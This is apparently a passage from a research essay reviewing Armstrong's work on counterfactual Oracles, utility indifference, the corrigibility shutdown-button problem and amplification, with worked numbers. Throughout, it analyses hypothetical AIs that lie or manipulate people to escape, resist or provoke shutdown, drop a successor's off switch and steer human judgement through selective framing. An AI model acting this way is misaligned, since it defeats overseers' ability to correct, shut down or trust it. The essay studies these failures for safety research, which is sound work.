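
### An Oracle that gains nothing by manipulation

Armstrong's undated slides, *AI safety*, include the warning "Lying is default!" on a page about asking an Oracle for advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start from a similarly pessimistic position in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assume that the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, so an ordinary Oracle would give that answer.

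Their counterfactual Oracle has no reason to. Usually, the system shuts the Oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from people for good. An automated system then waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity the Oracle has to predict and o is its answer. S is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score to an honest best estimate, and I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The Oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. This holds as long as the Oracle cannot tamper with the automated scoring.

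The drawback is that the Oracle predicts a world in which nobody has seen its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, and only a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true. With training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.

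Sometimes people want this. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes the answer will prevent them. A forecast of what would happen without the warning is then the useful one.

If the GodAI could be a counterfactual Oracle, people would not need a chain to establish its honesty, but they would have difficulty getting useful answers to the questions they want to ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that the Oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if people really test the treatment when an erasure happens, because otherwise there is no result to score. To get forecasts about a moral system, people would have to commit to adopting it after an erasure, without having read the forecast. The citizens in the health service would run a small risk of living for thirty years under their first rule, which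 would bring back the single wish that Armstrong wanted to avoid.

Checking by other AIs could cause trouble too. After an erasure, people must not ask a second Oracle the same question. If the first Oracle expects them to, it will predict a world where they act on the second Oracle's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth Oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that people consider safe, and people can then judge the results. For example, they might fund both the research project that the Oracle recommends and another chosen at random, then reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This is closer to the essay's confidence in human judgement, except that people judge what happened instead of a description of what would happen.

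A list of safe answers would be far too short for a forecast of a whole society. Splitting the forecast among several Oracles might not help, because each could supply a harmless piece of a dangerous message. This risk arises when people cannot check and reward one Oracle's piece before asking the next.

### Making an AI indifferent to shutdown

If a link fails, people can start again only if the AIs let them. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it can usually achieve more by continuing to run.

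In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person ready to detonate explosives if an AI turns against humanity. A very intelligent AI could take control of the detonator first. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utility function, the numerical measure of how much it values each outcome. The AI would then value being blown up exactly as much as it would have valued the explosives failing to go off, so it would have no reason to interfere with them.

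People could do this without understanding the AI's goals, if they applied the adjustment correctly. But the adjustment covers only one event. In the comments on Armstrong's 2010 post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, one reader objected that the AI would still take into account every other way of stopping it, and might appear cooperative until it could defeat them all. Armstrong conceded that the adjustment might make little difference in the explosives example.

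Armstrong also co-wrote *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which developed the idea further. In the paper, corrigibility means an AI's disposition to let its makers correct it or shut it down. A corrigible AI does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs or at least reports broken safety measures, and creates other AIs only if they are corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues study the simple case of an AI with a shutdown button. The AI takes an action, a, and then its programmers either press the button or leave it alone. U_N measures how well the AI achieves its normal goal, and U_S measures how well it shuts down. If the programmers press the button, the AI receives U_S plus a compensating term:

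f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

E is the expected value. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI and shutting down is worth 2. The compensating term is then 8, which makes shutdown worth 10 as well, so the AI gains nothing by preventing or causing it. The term depends only on what the AI did before the button press, so afterwards the AI does best by shutting down properly.

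A fixed bonus would be hard to get right. With a bonus of 3, shutdown would be worth only 5, and the AI would try to protect itself from the button. With a bonus of 20, shutdown would be worth 22, and the AI might do something alarming to make the programmers press the button.

### Would each link pass on the off switch?

The compensating term fails where it matters most in a chain. Suppose Link 1, with this kind of utility function, is designing Link 2. It can include an off switch, or save a little work by leaving it out. If Link 1 leaves the switch out, a later shutdown will go very badly, because Link 2 will keep running.

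| Link 1's design for Link 2 | Value of continuing | Value of shutdown | Compensating term | Shutdown plus compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an off switch | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Without an off switch | 10.1 | −1,000 | 1,010.1 | 10.1 |

The compensating term grows to cover the whole loss, so Link 1 prefers the design without the switch. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving is and however bad the failed shutdown would be. Link 1 does not object to the switch, but it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to include it. Without the switch, the engineers could press the button and stop Link 1 while every AI above it kept running.

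Armstrong had seen a related danger in 2010. He thought a self-improving AI would normally keep its indifference when it changed its utility function, but warned that this was not automatically true. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version of the method, in his 2015 paper *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, avoids the failure in the table. It still makes an AI act as if it had false beliefs, which can lead it to take bad gambles.

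If programmers instead told each AI to do whatever it takes to preserve the off switch, the AI might spend vast resources repeatedly checking that the switch still worked.

Soares and colleagues also found that the compensating term can encourage an AI to "manage the news". In their example, an AI values heads at 10 and tails at 0, so a fair coin toss is worth 5 to it. It can build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so continuing is worth 10, and the compensating term makes shutdown worth 10 too. The AI builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5, as if pressing the button after tails could prevent tails.

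A commenter on Armstrong's 2010 post had raised much the same objection, using a lottery as the example. Armstrong replied that his method applied to a single event that the AI could not influence, such as a quantum measurement, and the commenter accepted this. A button that people press when they are worried is different, because an AI can influence the people. In Armstrong's chain, an AI could trigger a restart with almost no effort, because any link that declares itself untrustworthy causes one. An AI that managed the news could therefore trigger a restart whenever its prospects looked poor.

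Soares and colleagues left the shutdown problem unsolved, but they considered failure to achieve corrigibility a sufficient reason to abandon a project. By that standard, nobody should build a chain until they know how to make each AI in it pass on the shutdown mechanism to the next.

Corrigibility has since become a goal for some leading AI companies, according to *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an interview Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, the researcher Max Harms argued that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal rather than a limit on its other goals. This might suit a chain, since an AI that cared only about staying correctable would not want to save effort by leaving out its successor's off switch. But Harms said essentially no experiments had yet tested the idea.

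### Amplification, a similar proposal

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, proposed a way to build a capable AI in stages that resembles the chain in some respects. A person first works with many copies of a simple AI to do more than the person could alone, which Christiano calls amplification. Developers then train a new, faster AI to do what the whole group does, a step called distillation. Copies of the new AI help the person in the next round, and so on. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary by Ajeya Cotra, expresses the hope that the resulting AI will perform extremely well and still serve its user's interests.

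A person takes part in every round of Christiano's process, whereas people in Armstrong's chain deal mainly with the lowest AI. But both proposals require some good property of each AI to carry over to the next, more capable one. Armstrong criticised this assumption in March 2018 in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*.

His main objection is that an AI may be safe only because of the limits on what it can do. A spam filter serves its users well as long as it cannot influence who sends or receives messages. A new AI might be as safe as its predecessor at the old tasks but become dangerous when it has harder tasks and more options. In the chain, Link 1 might correctly find that Link 2 is honest in every situation Link 1 can think of. But Link 2 could discover a way to gain power that never occurred to Link 1, and lying might then be worthwhile for the first time.

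Armstrong also worried that the process could unintentionally select for manipulative AIs. If the person always accepts the first plan they like, each round of training favours AIs that quickly produce likeable plans. Searching for corrupted AIs might favour those that look "more saintly than the saints", which a corrupted AI might manage more easily than an honest one.

The chain's restarts could have a similar effect. Suppose that 5% of attempts produce an honest chain that passes every check, 5% produce a dishonest chain that also passes, and the other 90% fail. People who keep restarting until a chain passes then have an even chance of ending up with a dishonest one. They can improve their odds by learning from each failure, but only if their changes make dishonest AIs rarer or easier to catch, rather than just making AIs better at passing the checks.

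Armstrong still saw some use for amplification. He thought a person helped by, say, the tenth AI in the series might be better than an unaided one at working out what humans value. People could then use the answer to build a Friendly AI directly. A short chain could serve the same purpose, and its top AI would not need to be anything like a GodAI.

### Can people judge what an AI describes to them?

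By 2018, Armstrong thought an AI could easily steer the human judgement the essay relies on. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* compares the person in Christiano's process to a king with all-seeing ministers, who summarise information and predict the results of policies. The ministers can push the king towards any decision through their choice of words, even if everything they say is true. A bias they all share would be enough to do this, even if they didn't conspire.

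The GodAI does both jobs. Armstrong's chain is a partial defence, since the lower links can look for misleading omissions. But he suggested in 2018 that a neutral summary might not exist, because every way of describing the options could change what the person wants. If so, even an honest link would have no correct version to compare the summary with.

Two weeks later, in *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) illustrated the problem with a valet who works for an ageing billionaire. The billionaire wants to look through the family photo albums before he divides his money among his grandnephews. He does not have time to see every picture, so the valet could decide the outcome by putting the best photos of one grandnephew on top. A loyal valet would choose a representative selection. But if the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows he also likes flattery,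 it is no longer clear which photos would be representative.

The valet has even more power if the billionaire decides to leave his money to charity and asks what makes a charity good. The valet's answer will shape the values the billionaire uses to choose. People who ask a GodAI to describe unfamiliar societies would often be in the billionaire's position, because they would be forming their values as they listened.

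Armstrong concluded that an AI can keep people in control of important long-term decisions only if it does almost all the work of finding out what they truly value. That work is a large part of the friendliness problem, which he had once hoped to replace with the easier problem of trust. The argument is most convincing where people have no settled views. Most people would probably reject permanent sedation for everyone under any fair description, so the essay's claim about human judgement may still hold for the worst outcomes.

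In the comments on *The limits of corrigibility*, Christiano suggested asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it admits that it wants to change the user's beliefs, the user can tell it to stop. If it lies, it will need more and more lies to stay consistent, and further questions may expose them. Armstrong answered that the AI could truthfully say it was helping the billionaire to write his will as well as possible.

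Another commenter, Wei Dai, described an AI that is entirely honest but has a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy. It might persuade people of something false while answering all their questions truthfully. Christiano accepted that people could reach wrong moral conclusions with an AI's help, as they can without it, and said he was not hoping for an AI that removed this risk. Similarly, Armstrong was willing in 2008 to settle for a good but less than ideal outcome.

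Armstrong still saw weaker forms of corrigibility as useful "training wheels" for people who use AIs as advisers while working on the problem of human values. He listed several techniques that might help, including indifference, accurate answers, and a second AI that looks for hidden flaws in a proposed outcome.

### Did the essay influence the later work?

The main evidence that the essay influenced Armstrong's later work is that he returned to the same problems within a few years. Both the essay and the work on Oracles have an AI predict and people decide, and the danger that a safe AI will produce an unsafe successor comes up repeatedly.

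But Armstrong does not cite the essay in *Utility indifference*, which has only three references, one of them to an Oracle paper then in preparation. *Thinking inside the box*, *Corrigibility* and *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* do not cite it either. Researchers often leave unpublished manuscripts out of formal papers, so these omissions are weak evidence on their own. The essay's absence from the two 2018 posts is more striking, because Armstrong was discussing a proposal much like his own on a website where writers link freely to old ideas.

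The evidence that the later work grew out of utility indifference is much stronger. In the comments on *ai indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong suggested passing an Oracle's answers through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing them before anyone saw them. The Oracle would then be indifferent to the effects of its answers. This is an early form of the counterfactual Oracle that he and O'Rourke described seven years later. Armstrong's slides also present a reward formula for an Oracle with erasure alongside a compensating term for changing an AI's goals safely.

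Armstrong may have had the chain in mind when he criticised amplification, but he did not say so, and he has no known later comments on the essay.
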